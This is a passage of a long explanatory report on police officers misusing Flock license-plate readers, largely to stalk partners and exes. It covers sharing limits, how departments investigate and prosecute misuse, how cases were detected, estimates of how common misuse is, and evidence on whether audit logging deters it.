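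Several places now share license-plate data only within their state. Police in Boulder, Colorado, block out-of-state agencies and filter out immigration searches, according to Axios' *Boulder police stop sharing license plate data with ICE-linked network* (2025). Police in Greeley, Colorado, have also ended out-of-state sharing, according to DeFlock The USA's *Greeley PD Tightens ALPR Rules, Cuts Out-of-State Data Sharing* (2026). This puts all the partners under the same state law, although San Francisco's experience shows that they may still run searches for other agencies. An agency could also rebuild much of the national network one partner at a time. Van Pelt reports in *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing* that one-to-one sharing has been growing as states tighten their laws, and suspects that agencies are using it to evade those laws.

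For most departments, the best compromise seems to be giving access to named partners within the state and requiring all other agencies to request each search. The partner agreement should forbid searches for anyone outside the group and require partners to show the case behind a search when the agency asks. Without the second term, the agreement leaves the agency no better able to check a search.

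Wide sharing can also lead a community to give up its cameras. Manor's police chief ended the department's Flock program within months of the Austin shootings, telling KUT News that his officers kept having to explain "when another agency misused the system". Austin can no longer ask Manor for help from those cameras, even when it has a good reason. Stateline's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026) counts more than 50 communities that had canceled contracts or deactivated cameras by August.

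## Investigating and punishing misuse

Milwaukee prosecutors filed a felony charge against a detective who had allegedly run 20 plate searches for personal reasons. In Jerome County, Idaho, a sheriff searched for his wife's car more than 700 times and faced no charge. Both men entered "test" as a reason. The outcomes differed partly because of state law and partly because Milwaukee's investigators had substantial evidence beyond the search log.

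### Steps after a suspicious search

There doesn't seem to be a standard procedure for these investigations, but the known cases suggest a sensible order.

1. **Suspend the account.** In Jerome County, a lieutenant reported the sheriff's searches in July 2025, but East Idaho News reports that they continued until mid-September. The sheriff still seems to have had access the following February.
2. **Save the records.** The agency should download the search log and save the sightings that the searches returned before the retention period ends. It should also check the officer's use of other databases. In Milwaukee, the detective had opened 17 police reports involving one victim's family, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee police Flock misuse, detective accused of misconduct*.
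3. **Compare the searches with shifts and case files.** The police chief in Mooresville, North Carolina, said the officer accused of tracking her boyfriend's ex-wife had used the cameras off duty at least twice, according to FOX LA's *Police officer arrested after using Flock cameras to track boyfriend's ex-wife* (2026). An off-duty search proves little unless it also has no case behind it.
4. **Warn the person whose car the officer searched for.** This should usually come before the interview, because the interview tells an armed officer that someone may have complained. The agency needs a safe way to reach her, since the officer may live with her or read her messages. It should also offer her the log entries, which the Braselton chief's former girlfriend lacked when she asked for a restraining order.
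5. **Interview the officer.** The Mooresville officer denied any personal use, investigators allege. An interviewer who already has the log and case files can test a denial like that. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the US Supreme Court barred prosecutors from using statements that officers made under threat of losing their jobs, so criminal investigators should hold their own separate interview.
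6. **Refer possible crimes to an outside agency.** Police in Katy, Texas, did this after an officer's ex-wife complained that he somehow knew where she was. FOX 26's *Former Katy police officer charged with stalking, misuse of official information* reports that the department suspended him, gave its findings to the district attorney and later fired him.
7. **Publish the outcome.** An agency can withhold the officer's name and still say how it found the searches, how many there were and what it did about them.

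Misuse cases can take months to become public. San Jose fired its officer in April 2026, but the police chief didn't disclose the case until September 11, according to Carscoops' *Cop Shared Flock Data With Woman's Alleged Abuser, But Won't Face Charges*.

### Who investigates a chief or a reviewer

In December 2025, Milwaukee police assigned two detectives to investigate the patrol officer who ran 179 searches. Prosecutors now allege that one of the detectives, who interviewed both victims, had misused the same system.

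The case against the detective began in February 2026 with an anonymous phone call to internal affairs, the division where he worked. The caller said a detective had put a GPS tracker on their car, but wouldn't name him "out of concern for the ramifications of doing so". A captain guessed which detective it was. An audit that grew out of the patrol officer's case then found that he had searched for the caller's car 17 times and another person's car three times between January 2024 and January 2025. He entered "test" and "training" as the reasons. The district attorney's investigators obtained records showing that he had bought the tracker, and the criminal complaint says he admitted in May to the tracking and the searches.

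The department suspended the detective with pay on March 13, about five weeks after the call. The same day, it gave the case to the district attorney because of the detective's role in the earlier investigation, Jannene (2026) reports in *Investigator In Flock Stalking Case Now Charged With Felony Misuse of System*. In July, prosecutors charged him with felony misconduct in public office, which carries up to three and a half years in prison, and with misdemeanor misuse of a GPS device. FOX6's *Milwaukee police Flock misuse, detective accused appears in court* reports that he made his first court appearance on July 17 and was due back in August.

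Handing the case to outsiders was right, but the department could have avoided much of the problem by checking its log first. All 20 searches were already there when it chose him as an investigator. A supervisor could have reviewed both detectives' searches in a few minutes before assigning them. An internal-affairs detective has little reason to keep testing cameras on the same private car.

A police chief or sheriff is harder to investigate because everyone with access to the evidence works for him. In Georgia, the state's bureau of investigation handled the Braselton case. In Idaho, the sheriff's chief deputy reported the sheriff to the state attorney general. The chief deputy also wanted to tell police in neighboring Twin Falls, whose cameras the searches had covered, but he says he had to wait until the state finished investigating.

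The attorney general's office ended its investigation in February 2026 without charges. It said it had no power over policy violations and couldn't tell other agencies what to do. When the chief deputy finally told Twin Falls, its police chief cut off the whole sheriff's office. He restored access 48 hours later, after the office had removed the sheriff from the system, adopted a policy it had never put in place and handed over its last two audits. Twin Falls got these changes because it could withhold data that the sheriff's office wanted.

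A department's policy should name in advance an outside investigator and someone outside the department who can have the vendor shut off the chief's account. In a city, the city manager could have that power. An elected sheriff usually has no local boss, so state law would probably have to give someone that power.

### Van Buren and the federal computer-crime law

*Van Buren v. United States* (2021) largely ruled out charging officers with valid accounts under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the most obvious federal law to use against them. The act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access.

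A police sergeant in Georgia used his patrol-car computer to look up a license plate in a law-enforcement database in exchange for money, although his department allowed searches only for police purposes. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* reports that federal prosecutors won a felony conviction, which an appeals court upheld.

Under the law, a person exceeds authorized access by using a computer they have permission to use to get information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that the sergeant wasn't entitled to get the record for a bribe. The Supreme Court decided that "so" refers only to the method, using a computer the person has permission to use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law therefore covers people who get into files, folders or databases that their access doesn't extend to. The sergeant had access to the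 database, so his motive made no difference. The Court reversed his conviction by six votes to three on June 3, 2021, according to the U.S. Supreme Court docket for *No. 19-783*.

The majority worried that the government's reading would make it a crime to send a personal email from a work computer against an employer's rules. That is a strong objection to using a general computer law to punish database misuse, but the ruling left a gap. EPIC's *Supreme Court Rules Officer's Improper Access to License Plate Record* (2021), a response from a privacy group that had filed a brief in the case, called for enforceable rules against misuse of personal information in government databases. There is still no federal law on how police use plate readers.

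The sergeant looked up a registration record rather than camera sightings, but the same reasoning should apply to both. An officer with a valid account who looks up his wife's car is in the sergeant's position. This may not be true of a former employee whose account nobody closed, or an officer who uses a colleague's login, because prosecutors could argue that they had no authorization at all. Account limits therefore have some legal value too. The federal law might apply to someone whose account can't search but who finds a way to search anyway. It doesn't apply to someone who only breaks a policy on the purpose of searches.

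### State offenses

Prosecution depends mostly on state law. *Automatic License Plate Recognition Systems* (2025), a survey by the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association, found that 23 states regulated plate readers in September 2025 and that most of these laws include civil or criminal penalties. The Washington Post counted at least eight states that have made misuse a crime.

Georgia has one of the clearest laws against misuse. It covers anyone who knowingly "requests, uses, obtains, or attempts to obtain" police plate data under false pretenses or for any purpose other than law enforcement, according to the text on Justia. The word "requests" should cover an officer who asks a colleague to run the search. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the officer followed or frightened anyone, and each offense counts separately. The crime is a misdemeanor "of a high and aggravated nature",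 and the Georgia Attorney General's *Official Opinion 2018-3* (2018) requires police to fingerprint anyone charged with it. Officers are still being charged, including a former officer in Norcross in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Former Georgia police officer charged with misuse of license plate reader system*.

Idaho's plate-reader law bans personal use and requires agencies to log every search and audit the logs twice a year. But the only consequences it lists for misuse are discipline, administrative penalties and "criminal prosecution, if applicable", so prosecutors have to find another crime that fits. The attorney general told The Washington Post that misuse is not a "standalone crime" in Idaho and that he is working with legislators to change that.

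A criminal law like Georgia's would have made it easier to prosecute the Idaho sheriff, but a conviction would still have been uncertain because prosecutors would have had to persuade a jury that he wasn't testing the system.

Elsewhere, prosecutors rely on broader laws, such as those against misconduct in public office in Wisconsin and misuse of official information in Texas. *Five Indianapolis police officers charged for misusing Flock cameras* (Cassel, 2026) reports fraud and misconduct charges against the five. Some states also have computer laws broader than the federal one. The North Carolina charge falls under a computer-access law. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *All charges held for court against former Schuylkill County police officer* describes 21 felony counts of unlawful computer use against a man accused of searching a different police database after his department had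 fired him.

The number and severity of charges vary widely. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, faces 100 felony counts, according to *Police Officer Racks Up 100 Felony Counts Allegedly Using Flock Cameras* (King, 2026). The Milwaukee patrol officer, who ran 179 searches, pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor.

California law on the misuse of plate data is unclear. San Jose's police chief said no charges were brought there because the laws against improper access to confidential criminal databases don't cover plate data in the same way. But a former officer in Costa Mesa pleaded guilty to misdemeanors that included unauthorized computer access, according to Ban the Cams' *Ex-Costa Mesa police officer accused of using Flock cameras* (2026). He had also used the state's law-enforcement database and violated a restraining order, which probably made him easier to prosecute.

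### What a log can prove

A log shows which account ran a search, but not who was using the account. The Indianapolis officer accused of tracking his ex-wife under a colleague's login told investigators that the colleague had logged in on his laptop during a field training exercise, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026).

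The log also records only the reason the officer chose to enter. According to the Idaho attorney general's letter, the sheriff looked up his wife's plate about 152 times in one month, but his stated purpose was to check the system's reliability before a contract decision. Investigators concluded that they couldn't prove a crime beyond a reasonable doubt.

Some evidence weighed against the sheriff's explanation. His chief deputy said the office normally ran tests on county vehicles driven along known routes. A tester has to know where a car went to tell whether a camera missed it, so investigators can ask anyone who claims to have been testing to provide the route and the results. The Milwaukee detective's entries were as vague as the sheriff's, but prosecutors there had a tracker, its purchase records and an admission.

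A log is more persuasive when investigators combine it with evidence of the officer's movements. Prosecutors say another Indianapolis officer arrived at a woman's gym within an hour of her at least nine times between June 12 and August 1, 2026. In San Jose, the log showed that the officer had retrieved the data, but investigators knew to look only because of a woman's report. She told them that the man she accused of abuse seemed to know where she was, and that his cousin was a police officer.

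A department needs less proof to fire an officer than a prosecutor needs to convict one. When a criminal case fails because the prosecutor cannot prove motive, the department can still discipline the officer for an unexplained search.

### Sentences, firings and resignations

By late September 2026, The Washington Post had raised its count of police employees charged with or accused of misuse to at least 100. Outcomes in the cases that have ended range from prison to quietly leaving the job.

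| Officer | Conduct besides the searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Riverside County, California, deputy | Followed his former fiancée and hid a camera in her roommate's bathroom, prosecutors said | Convicted on 10 charges; six years in prison |
| Frazer Township, Pennsylvania, officer | Armed confrontation with his wife, according to police | Guilty plea to stalking and official oppression; about 11 months in jail |
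| Kechi, Kansas, lieutenant | Texts demanding to know where his ex-wife had taken their children | Fired; guilty plea to computer crime and stalking; 18 months' probation |
| Orange City, Florida, officer | Allegedly grabbed his girlfriend and reminded her that he carried a gun | No-contest plea to unauthorized computer use; five years' probation and a $618 fine |
| San Jose, California, officer | Passed information on a woman's car to her alleged abuser | Fired; no charges |
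| Wisconsin sheriff's deputy | None reported | Lost his job; no charges |
| Jerome County, Idaho, sheriff | None that prosecutors could prove was a crime | Retired early; no charges |

The number of searches explains little of this. The Idaho sheriff ran far more than the Orange City officer, who searched for his girlfriend and her parents at least 108 times. The heaviest sentence, six years, followed a long stalking campaign, so it does not indicate the usual punishment for misusing a plate reader. The deputy's lawyer said the plate-reader part of the case concerned a man who had driven away from a bar with the former fiancée, and that the deputy was worried about her.

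404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People* reports that in the Orange City case, a colleague saw a picture of the woman's car on the officer's screen and told him to stop because he could get in trouble. The officer said he would stop. A rule requiring officers to report suspected misuse might have brought in a supervisor at that point.

The Institute for Justice found that nearly all the officers in its review of stalking cases faced charges and lost their jobs. This finding probably overstates how often misuse leads to punishment, because the group works from media reports and public records, and an arrest is much more likely to make the news than a resignation.

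Resignation can cut an inquiry short. FOX 10's *Apache Junction officer accused of misusing Flock license plate reader resigned* describes an Arizona officer who left before his department could fire him. FOX 10's *Chandler police officer admits to misusing Flock camera system and resigns* describes a similar resignation in nearby Chandler, where the officer admitted misuse. An agency should finish its investigation anyway and send the findings to the state body that certifies police. Kansas revoked the Kechi lieutenant's certification, but it isn't publicly known whether the San Jose officer lost his, so he may be able to work for another department.

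### Victims whom officials turned away

A mother in Leechburg, Pennsylvania, told The Washington Post that officials at the police department and the district attorney's office dismissed her repeated warnings that her husband, the Frazer Township officer, was stalking and threatening her. She had unusually good evidence, because he had sent her the screenshot of her plate in the search results with the message "Plate readers dont lie".

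Within days, according to a police report, he confronted her at her parents' home with a gun, shoved her and her 4-year-old son, and threatened to kill himself. He told the Post that he regretted misusing the plate reader but disputed the report's account of the confrontation. After his arrest, audits showed he had used the system from his phone and computer while off duty, according to the local news site TribLive. He had worked for Frazer Township for about a month, WPXI reports. The woman told the court that he had tracked her plate more than 250 times.

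Other women had nobody obvious to report the misuse to. The Braselton chief's former girlfriend asked the Post, "who do you turn the chief of police in to?" A Wisconsin sheriff's deputy said that a fellow deputy she had been involved with searched for her plate 16 times in one day. She didn't leave her house for a week, and said the lack of criminal charges had made it harder to move on.

People who report misuse may feel exposed even when the department acts on their report. The anonymous caller in Milwaukee was "visibly shaken" by the investigation and upset that officials had identified them, according to the criminal complaint. The department had good reason to investigate a detective suspected of stalking, but anyone taking an anonymous report should explain at the start that the evidence may reveal who made it. A complaint line run by a prosecutor or state agency would also have spared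 the caller from phoning the detective's own division.

Complaints about plate searches are much easier to check than most reports of stalking. Someone with access to the log can search it for the complainant's plate and see within minutes whether the officer has looked it up. If Frazer Township had done that when the Leechburg woman first complained, it could have cut off her husband's access and had evidence for a stalking case. A blank result wouldn't prove she was wrong, since he might have used another agency's system, a colleague's login or a tracker on her car.

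## Whether the controls deter and catch misuse

Flock's defenders and critics cite the same arrests. Defenders say the search log supplied the evidence, while critics say officers had often been searching for months before anyone looked at it. Public records and news reports show how misuse was discovered in many of the known cases and how long it lasted in some of them. They provide much less information about how many officers misuse plate readers undetected, and very little about how many are deterred by the logging.

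### Counting the known cases

The Washington Post's first count, in August 2026, was 50 officers. Police or prosecutors said 26 of them had tracked wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet, and 46 had used Flock. Within about a week the newspaper had confirmed more than a dozen other cases, according to a follow-up story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted. By late September its count had reached at least 100.

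The Institute for Justice has a longer list, with 279 entries in the latest copy, up from the 227 that *Police Investigator Accused of Making Over 4,000 Illegal Flock Camera Searches* (Wilkins, 2026) gives for September 13. About three dozen entries are wrongful stops and other errors, and another 28 or so are policy breaches such as unauthorized data sharing. The remaining 215 or so each concern one person accused of using a plate reader for private or unexplained reasons. The list leaves out readers mounted on vehicles, so misuse of those systems doesn't appear.

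The two counts aren't independent. Both rely on news reports and public records, and the Post took some of its cases from the institute's list.

Both also depend heavily on how hard people look for misuse. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that in late July the institute knew of 27 cases in nine states and none in Texas. The institute's list of stalking cases now includes six from Texas, and it dates five of them to before that count, including one to January 2022. Most of the growth since July probably comes from the discovery of older misuse, so it can't show whether misuse is rising or falling.

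### How 90 stalking cases came to light

The institute's list of romantic stalking cases had 90 entries by November 2026. Most entries omit how the case was discovered, but other reporting includes this for some of them.

| What first brought the searches to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| A victim's complaint, or a victim's own check of released logs | 14 |
| An internal audit | 12 |
| An alert from Flock's software | 7 |
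| A reporter | 5 |
| A colleague | 1 |
| Unknown | 51 |

Classifying a few of these cases required judgment. The Orange City, Florida, case counts as a victim's complaint, although a colleague had seen the woman's car on the officer's screen. News 6's *Orange City officer accused of stalking woman using license plate readers* (2025) reports that complaints led to the audit of his searches. Three Savannah cases count as software alerts because the mayor credits the software, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Tool for tracking Flock camera access leads to more police abuse allegations* (2026). One of the 12 audits involved an officer in Goodyear, Arizona, who is almost certainly the unnamed officer in an earlier entry by the institute. The label "internal audit" is generous, since a complaint or a news story may have prompted some of the audits.

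Among the 39 cases where it is known how the misuse came to light, agencies' audits and alerts uncovered 19, and victims and reporters uncovered another 19. A lieutenant noticed the remaining case, that of the Idaho sheriff he worked for. The controls therefore caught a larger share than the institute reports in its own summary, where it says that internal investigations first found only a few cases and that most surfaced after victims reported them. The summary may well have been right when the article first appeared in April 2026, since at least 15 of the 19 cases that agencies found came to light in July or August.

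Twelve of those 19 were in Georgia, during the state's wave of audits. Elsewhere, victims and reporters uncovered 17 of the 25 cases with a known origin. The logs were much the same in every state, but more agencies in Georgia seem to have been reading them.

The 51 unknown cases could change this picture. A department that catches an officer through its own audit has good reason to say so in its press release, so the unknown cases probably include more outside tips than audits. That is only a guess, and some of these cases began with a supervisor's suspicion that nobody made public.

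Victims often found out about the searches because the officer told them, as the officers in Braselton, Orange City and Pennsylvania did. They would have had far less to report if the officer had kept quiet. The Washington Post reported that some women learned of the searches only when an internal-affairs investigator called.

In other cases, a complaint about something else exposed the searches. 404 Media's *Florida Deputy of the Year Used Flock to Stalk Ex* describes a Brevard County deputy whose former girlfriend sent the sheriff's office a letter with a long list of complaints. Investigators found the plate searches while looking into it, and might not have found them otherwise.

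Reporters have also found patterns that agencies missed in cases outside the stalking list. According to the Institute for Justice, USA Today reporters were the first to notice that one officer in Eastpointe, Michigan, had searched for a single plate more than 600 times over ten months, and that another had searched for the same plate 60 times in one day.

### How long the searches went on

Time to detection runs from an officer's first improper search until someone who can stop the misuse notices it. Cases with thousands of alleged searches are the most useful for studying this, because the pattern must have been visible almost from the start.

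| Place | Alleged improper searches | Period | Average per day | What brought them to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lufkin, Texas | More than 10,000 | More than a year | About 25 | Department learned of possible problems, then audited |
| Greenfield, Indiana | More than 6,000 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kingsville, Texas | About 5,300 | About 7 months | About 25 | Unknown; a supervisor confronted him |
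| Albany County, New York | More than 4,000 | About 21 months | About 6 | Unknown |
| Jackson County, Indiana | More than 2,000 | About 9 months | About 8 | Internal audit |
| Haines City, Florida | 717 | 21 months | About 1 | Unknown |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 | 10 days | About 3 | Quarterly audit |

The Lufkin officer allegedly searched for 11 people, including his former girlfriend and people she knew. King reports that the audit started only after the department learned of potential issues. At 25 a day, his searches would have numbered about 750 after the first month, and anyone reading the log then would have found them.

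A sheriff's deputy in Greenfield faces more than 400 felony charges over searches for his wife, an ex-girlfriend and other people he knew. The Institute for Justice's short entry on the case omits when the searches began and who noticed them.

The Kingsville detective's alleged targets included two officials of a nearby town who were in a relationship with each other, one of whom was also in a relationship with him. KRIS 6 News' *Kingsville police officer resigned after being confronted over personal use* reports that he resigned the same day his supervisor confronted him, and that the department later sustained a policy violation. Because he resigned so quickly, there is little public explanation of how the supervisor found out.

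An Albany County investigator allegedly searched for five people. WSHU's *Albany County Sheriff's investigator searched Flock cameras for ex's car 3,000 times* (2026) reports that most of the searches were for her ex-girlfriend's vehicle. She faces two misdemeanor charges. The sheriff had considered her one of his best employees, which may explain why nobody checked her searches. After her arrest, the office limited access to supervisors and told internal affairs to audit the log every 30 days, Wilkins reports. Such an audit in the first month would have covered about 190 of her searches.

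In the Jackson County case, a quick read of the search log would have been enough to raise suspicion. All of the deputy's alleged searches were for one plate, and 95.3 MNC's *Former Jackson County sheriff's deputy arrested after Flock audit* (2026) reports that the log listed the reason as "city planning/traffic analysis". A deputy has no obvious need to study traffic by following one car. Korn Country's *Former Jackson County deputy arrested for improperly using Flock system* (2026) reports that the searches ran from December 2025 to August 2026, when an internal audit found them.

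Some of these totals may overstate how often an officer deliberately looked. A browser bookmark inflated one officer's log in Surprise, Arizona, and 25 searches a day for seven months is a lot to enter by hand. Even if half the entries were accidental repeats, the log still showed the same user searching for the same cars week after week.

The table can't give a typical time to detection because it covers extreme cases. News reports favor large numbers of searches, and an officer who runs five may never be counted. In the cases listed, most of the delay came from nobody checking the logs, which would have shown a suspicious pattern within days or weeks.

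Departments can shorten the time that misuse goes undetected by auditing more often. The police department in Temple, Texas, had used Flock for years, but under a new chief it began auditing twice a month. KXXV's *Temple neighbors push back on Flock cameras after officer resigns* reports that an audit found misuse by an officer, who resigned. If the department keeps to this schedule, it should catch future misuse within weeks instead of years.

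### How common misuse might be

About 215 people have been accused of misuse, equal to about 1 in 650 of Flock's 140,000 active users. The true share of users who misuse the system is very unlikely to be much lower. The 215 accumulated over several years and include some users of other systems and people who may turn out to be innocent, but they exclude anyone who hasn't been caught.

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that has invested in Flock, called the 40 or so cases then known "an infinitesimally small number" compared with the hundreds of thousands of officers nationwide. The known cases did involve a tiny share of officers, but they left out any misuse by officers whose searches nobody had checked. The number of known cases has since grown about fivefold because more agencies and reporters checked.

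Georgia's cases give a rough estimate of what a wider search would find. About 80 of the 215 cases, more than a third, come from Georgia, which has about 3 percent of the country's population. If every state had found as many cases per resident, the total would be around 2,400, or 1.7 percent of Flock's users. This is probably too high, since Flock is based in Atlanta and its cameras may be unusually common in Georgia, though many Georgia agencies may not have checked yet.

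In Milwaukee, which has a large police department, prosecutors have charged two of the roughly 600 officers who had access to the license-plate database, or about 1 in 300. Milwaukee drew attention because of a scandal, so this rate isn't typical either.

An officer's own impression of how common misuse is can be just as misleading. In Niceville, Florida, an internal-affairs investigation found that an officer had run 192 inappropriate searches, and he later pleaded no contest to charges including stalking. He told The Washington Post that "pretty much everybody" in the department used the system improperly. The police chief replied that an audit had found only one person out of compliance. Both the fired officer and the chief had an obvious personal interest in what they claimed about the rest of the department.

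### Minnesota's audit of driver-record searches

The closest thing to a thorough study of police database misuse predates most of these cameras. In 2012 Minnesota's legislature had its Office of the Legislative Auditor examine how police used the state's driver's license records, which include photographs and addresses. The resulting report, *Law Enforcement's Use of State Databases* (2013), found that more than 11,000 law-enforcement users had run about 3.8 million queries through a state website in one year.

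The auditors reported that state investigations had established that 88 people, or 0.8 percent of users, misused the data that year. The audit trail, the same kind of record as Flock's search log, also showed that more than half of all users had made questionable queries. At the same rates, Flock's 140,000 users would include about 1,100 misusers a year and more than 70,000 people who had made questionable queries.

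Neither figure is a rate of misuse. The 88 are the people investigators found at fault. That count leaves out anyone who never came under suspicion, so it depends on how many complaints came in and how many investigations the state opened.

The larger number may include legitimate searches. The auditors called queries questionable if a user looked up people with the same name or surname, or searched disproportionately for one sex. But a Minnesota officer named Johnson will look up other Johnsons in ordinary work, and an officer whose cases mostly involve men will mostly search for men. The minutes of the Minnesota Legislative Audit Commission (2013) record that nobody had determined whether these queries were work or misuse.

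A stricter test flagged 79 users, close to the earlier 88. The auditors called these users "very suspicious" because they ran more than 500 queries in a month or because at least 70 percent of their queries were for one sex, according to CBS News' *Auditor Says Minn. Police's Data Use Has Problems*. The auditors sent those names to the state for review. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Audit finds common misuse of Minnesota driver data* (2013) reports 78. The two tests gave similar numbers partly by luck, since a slightly different threshold would have changed the result.

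Some of the documented misuse was mere curiosity. In one month, 110 users ran 158 searches on the same murder victim. Plate logs must also contain single searches like these, which victims and reporters are unlikely to notice. This is the main reason to think that many more people have misused plate readers at least once than have used them for stalking.

From this evidence, a misuse rate between 1 in 650 and 1 in 50 users seems plausible, with the higher rates more likely if a single search out of curiosity counts as misuse. The range is wide because no agency has published a proper check of randomly chosen users against their case files.

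The Minnesota audit also describes a monitoring failure that plate-reader agencies could easily repeat. A Department of Natural Resources employee made about 19,000 queries over nearly five years, almost all for women. State officials reviewed the 50 heaviest users every month, but he never made the list because his queries were so spread out. He averaged about 330 a month, more than ten times the average user's total. The investigation started with a note left on a colleague's vehicle.

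Once investigators checked the audit trail, they found the evidence to fire and charge him. A review that ranked users by how lopsided their searches were, rather than by how many they ran, might have found him years earlier. Software that flags only heavy use would have the same weakness, though Flock's apparently also looks for repeated searches of one plate.

### Whether logging deters officers

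Nearly all the officers in the 90 stalking cases seem to have searched under their own names, and they knew or should have known that the system recorded them. The only clear exception is the Indianapolis officer accused of using a colleague's login. KEDT's *Former Katy officer faces charges after allegedly using Flock cameras* (2026) reports that police in Katy, Texas, have described their audit trail as "permanent and unalterable", but the officer they fired had allegedly searched for his ex-partner more than 2,000 times in 11 months.

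Some of them also typed false reasons, which suggests they knew their searches were logged but didn't expect anyone to check the log against other evidence. The Niceville officer came close to saying so when he complained that his department didn't audit the system as much as it should.

But arrests of officers are poor evidence of whether the controls deter misuse, because an officer deterred by the log never runs the search and so isn't counted. If logging stopped 90 of 100 officers who would otherwise have misused the database, news reports could cover only the other ten. To measure deterrence, researchers need to compare searches with and without a control, or before and after it was introduced.

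Criminologists have generally found that a high chance of getting caught deters people more than a severe punishment does. This fits the view of Atstupenas, the police chiefs' lawyer, that officers must be certain someone reads the log. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, though, and an officer obsessed with a former partner may not consider the chance of getting caught.

Minnesota offers a crude before-and-after comparison. Queries of the driver-record website fell sharply in August 2011, when local agencies received a warning about misuse, the Star Tribune reports. The auditors thought that users might have stopped misusing the site, become reluctant to use it even for proper work, or both. Some may also have switched to another state system that gave officers the same records. By early 2012, officers were running more than three times as many driver queries there as on the website.

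Some officers do seem to have been reluctant. A lawyer who defended a Minnesota county in a misuse lawsuit said the attention had a "chilling effect on legitimate law enforcement use", according to MPR News' *Minnesota audit finds half of cops did questionable searches*. He was defending a client, but his worry is fair for plate readers too, since an officer who fears an audit might not look for a getaway car.

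Minnesota then tightened its system. An April 2014 update from the Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor lists random audits, a tool that looks for unusual patterns and a required purpose for every search that shows a driver's photograph. Between 2013 and 2015, the state disclosed only a few cases of police employees being disciplined. The controls may have worked, or the agencies may have punished fewer of the people they caught. Discipline had already been light. According to CBS News, 44 of the 88 people in the audit received a letter, the state suspended or otherwise penalized the database access of 28, and agencies fired two.

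### The hospital experiment

The best evidence on deterrence comes from a hospital study. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) examined staff at a large academic medical center who had opened patients' records without a work reason. Like police, these employees had valid accounts, and the hospital's software logged what they opened.

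Between January and July 2018, the software flagged 444 employees. The hospital picked 219 at random and emailed each of them the same night, saying that the system had identified their access and that it was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. No one was punished until the trial ended.

| | Warned by email | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Improperly opened records again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
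| Average number of improper accesses | 1.02 | 2.45 |

The email cut repeat offenses by 95 percent. It threatened no particular punishment, so it mainly worked by telling people that someone had noticed what they did. In the group that got no email, 313 of the 326 repeat accesses were to the same patient's record as the first, which resembles an officer searching for the same plate again.

The study warrants caution because one of the three researchers worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records, and because the paper contains errors. It is labeled nonrandomized but describes random selection, and its methods section mentions a statistical test on hospitals' Medicaid costs that must have come from a different study. These errors suggest careless editing, but they don't account for the difference between 2 and 40 percent.

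It's unclear whether the result would carry over to police. Many of the hospital employees may have been curious about a relative or a colleague, and a polite email can embarrass such a person into stopping. An officer who looks up his former wife eight times a day is in a different state of mind and may not respond the same way. The trial also included only people who had already broken the rule once, so it doesn't show whether monitoring stops a first offense.

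The same approach would be easy to try with plate readers. Software could message an officer after, say, the fifth search for one plate with no matching case, and ask for an explanation. Answering would take an innocent officer about a minute. If the pattern already suggests stalking, the case needs an investigator instead, because a message could tip the officer off.

### What defenders and critics make of the arrests

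Known cases give some support to Flock Safety's argument that people who abuse technology would behave badly without it and be less likely to get caught. A jealous officer has always been able to sit in a car outside someone's house, which leaves no time-stamped record. In nearly every known case, the log at least confirmed the searches, and Flock's software or an agency's own audit uncovered 19 of the 39 stalking cases in which it is known how the misuse came to light. Langley told The Washington Post that "Flock actually found cops that abused their power." *The audit is not your enemy*, by the school-safety group Safe Schools for Alex, makes the same argument to police and says that Flock flagged the irregular pattern in Bibb County, Georgia, before the sheriff's internal audit.

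Critics can accept nearly all of this and still object that Langley's sentence fits the seven cases that began with an alert but not the 14 in which a victim came forward first and the log only corroborated her account. The cameras also enabled misconduct by letting an officer follow someone around the clock from a laptop, which few stalkers could do by sitting in a car. Torin Monahan, who studies surveillance at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told The Washington Post that Flock's resistance to stricter oversight offered only "a performance of accountability". He said this before Flock announced its August changes, some of which may meet his objection.

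The tally supports the critics on the years before mid-2026, when logs mostly confirmed misuse that a victim or reporter had already found. Since then, agencies that read their logs have found a good deal of misuse, the best evidence so far that logs can catch it. It is unclear whether this will continue once the publicity fades, because Minnesota also got stricter after a scandal and then reported very few cases.

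### Data that would settle the question

Agencies could start by publishing, for every case, the date of the first improper search, the date someone noticed, and what led them to look. That would fill in the 51 unknown cases and show whether the time to detection is falling. An agency that writes "an audit found the searches" should add whether the audit was already scheduled.

The share of misuse that audits catch is harder to measure, but it could be estimated from victims' complaints. Suppose 20 people in departments that already audit every month each complain about a different officer, and their complaints turn out to be true. If the audits had already identified 15 of those officers, they catch about 75 percent of this kind of misuse. This estimate would be somewhat too high, since officers whose misuse is obvious enough for a victim to notice are probably also easier to find in a log.

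Flock already has most of the data needed to measure deterrence. It says it keeps search logs permanently, so an outside researcher could apply one fixed rule to every month since 2022, such as counting users who searched for the same plate more than 30 times with no case number. The rule would pick up the same behavior in every year, whereas arrests for misuse rise whenever agencies look harder for it.

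Agencies also turned on Flock's flagging software at different times. If suspicious patterns fell in each agency soon after it told its officers about the software, but not in agencies still waiting for it, that would be good evidence of deterrence. Researchers should also check the same officers' searches in driver records and other vendors' systems, since Minnesota's experience suggests that some users will search elsewhere instead. The best test would be an experiment in which Flock randomly chose which agencies got the software first. Flock has promised to require the software everywhere by the end of 2026, which leaves little time for that experiment, but it could still randomly choose which officers receive a warning message.

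## Approval before the search, and shorter storage

Logs and audits can catch misuse only after an officer has seen the results. An agency can also require officers to get permission before they search, or keep so little data that a search shows them little.

### A supervisor's approval

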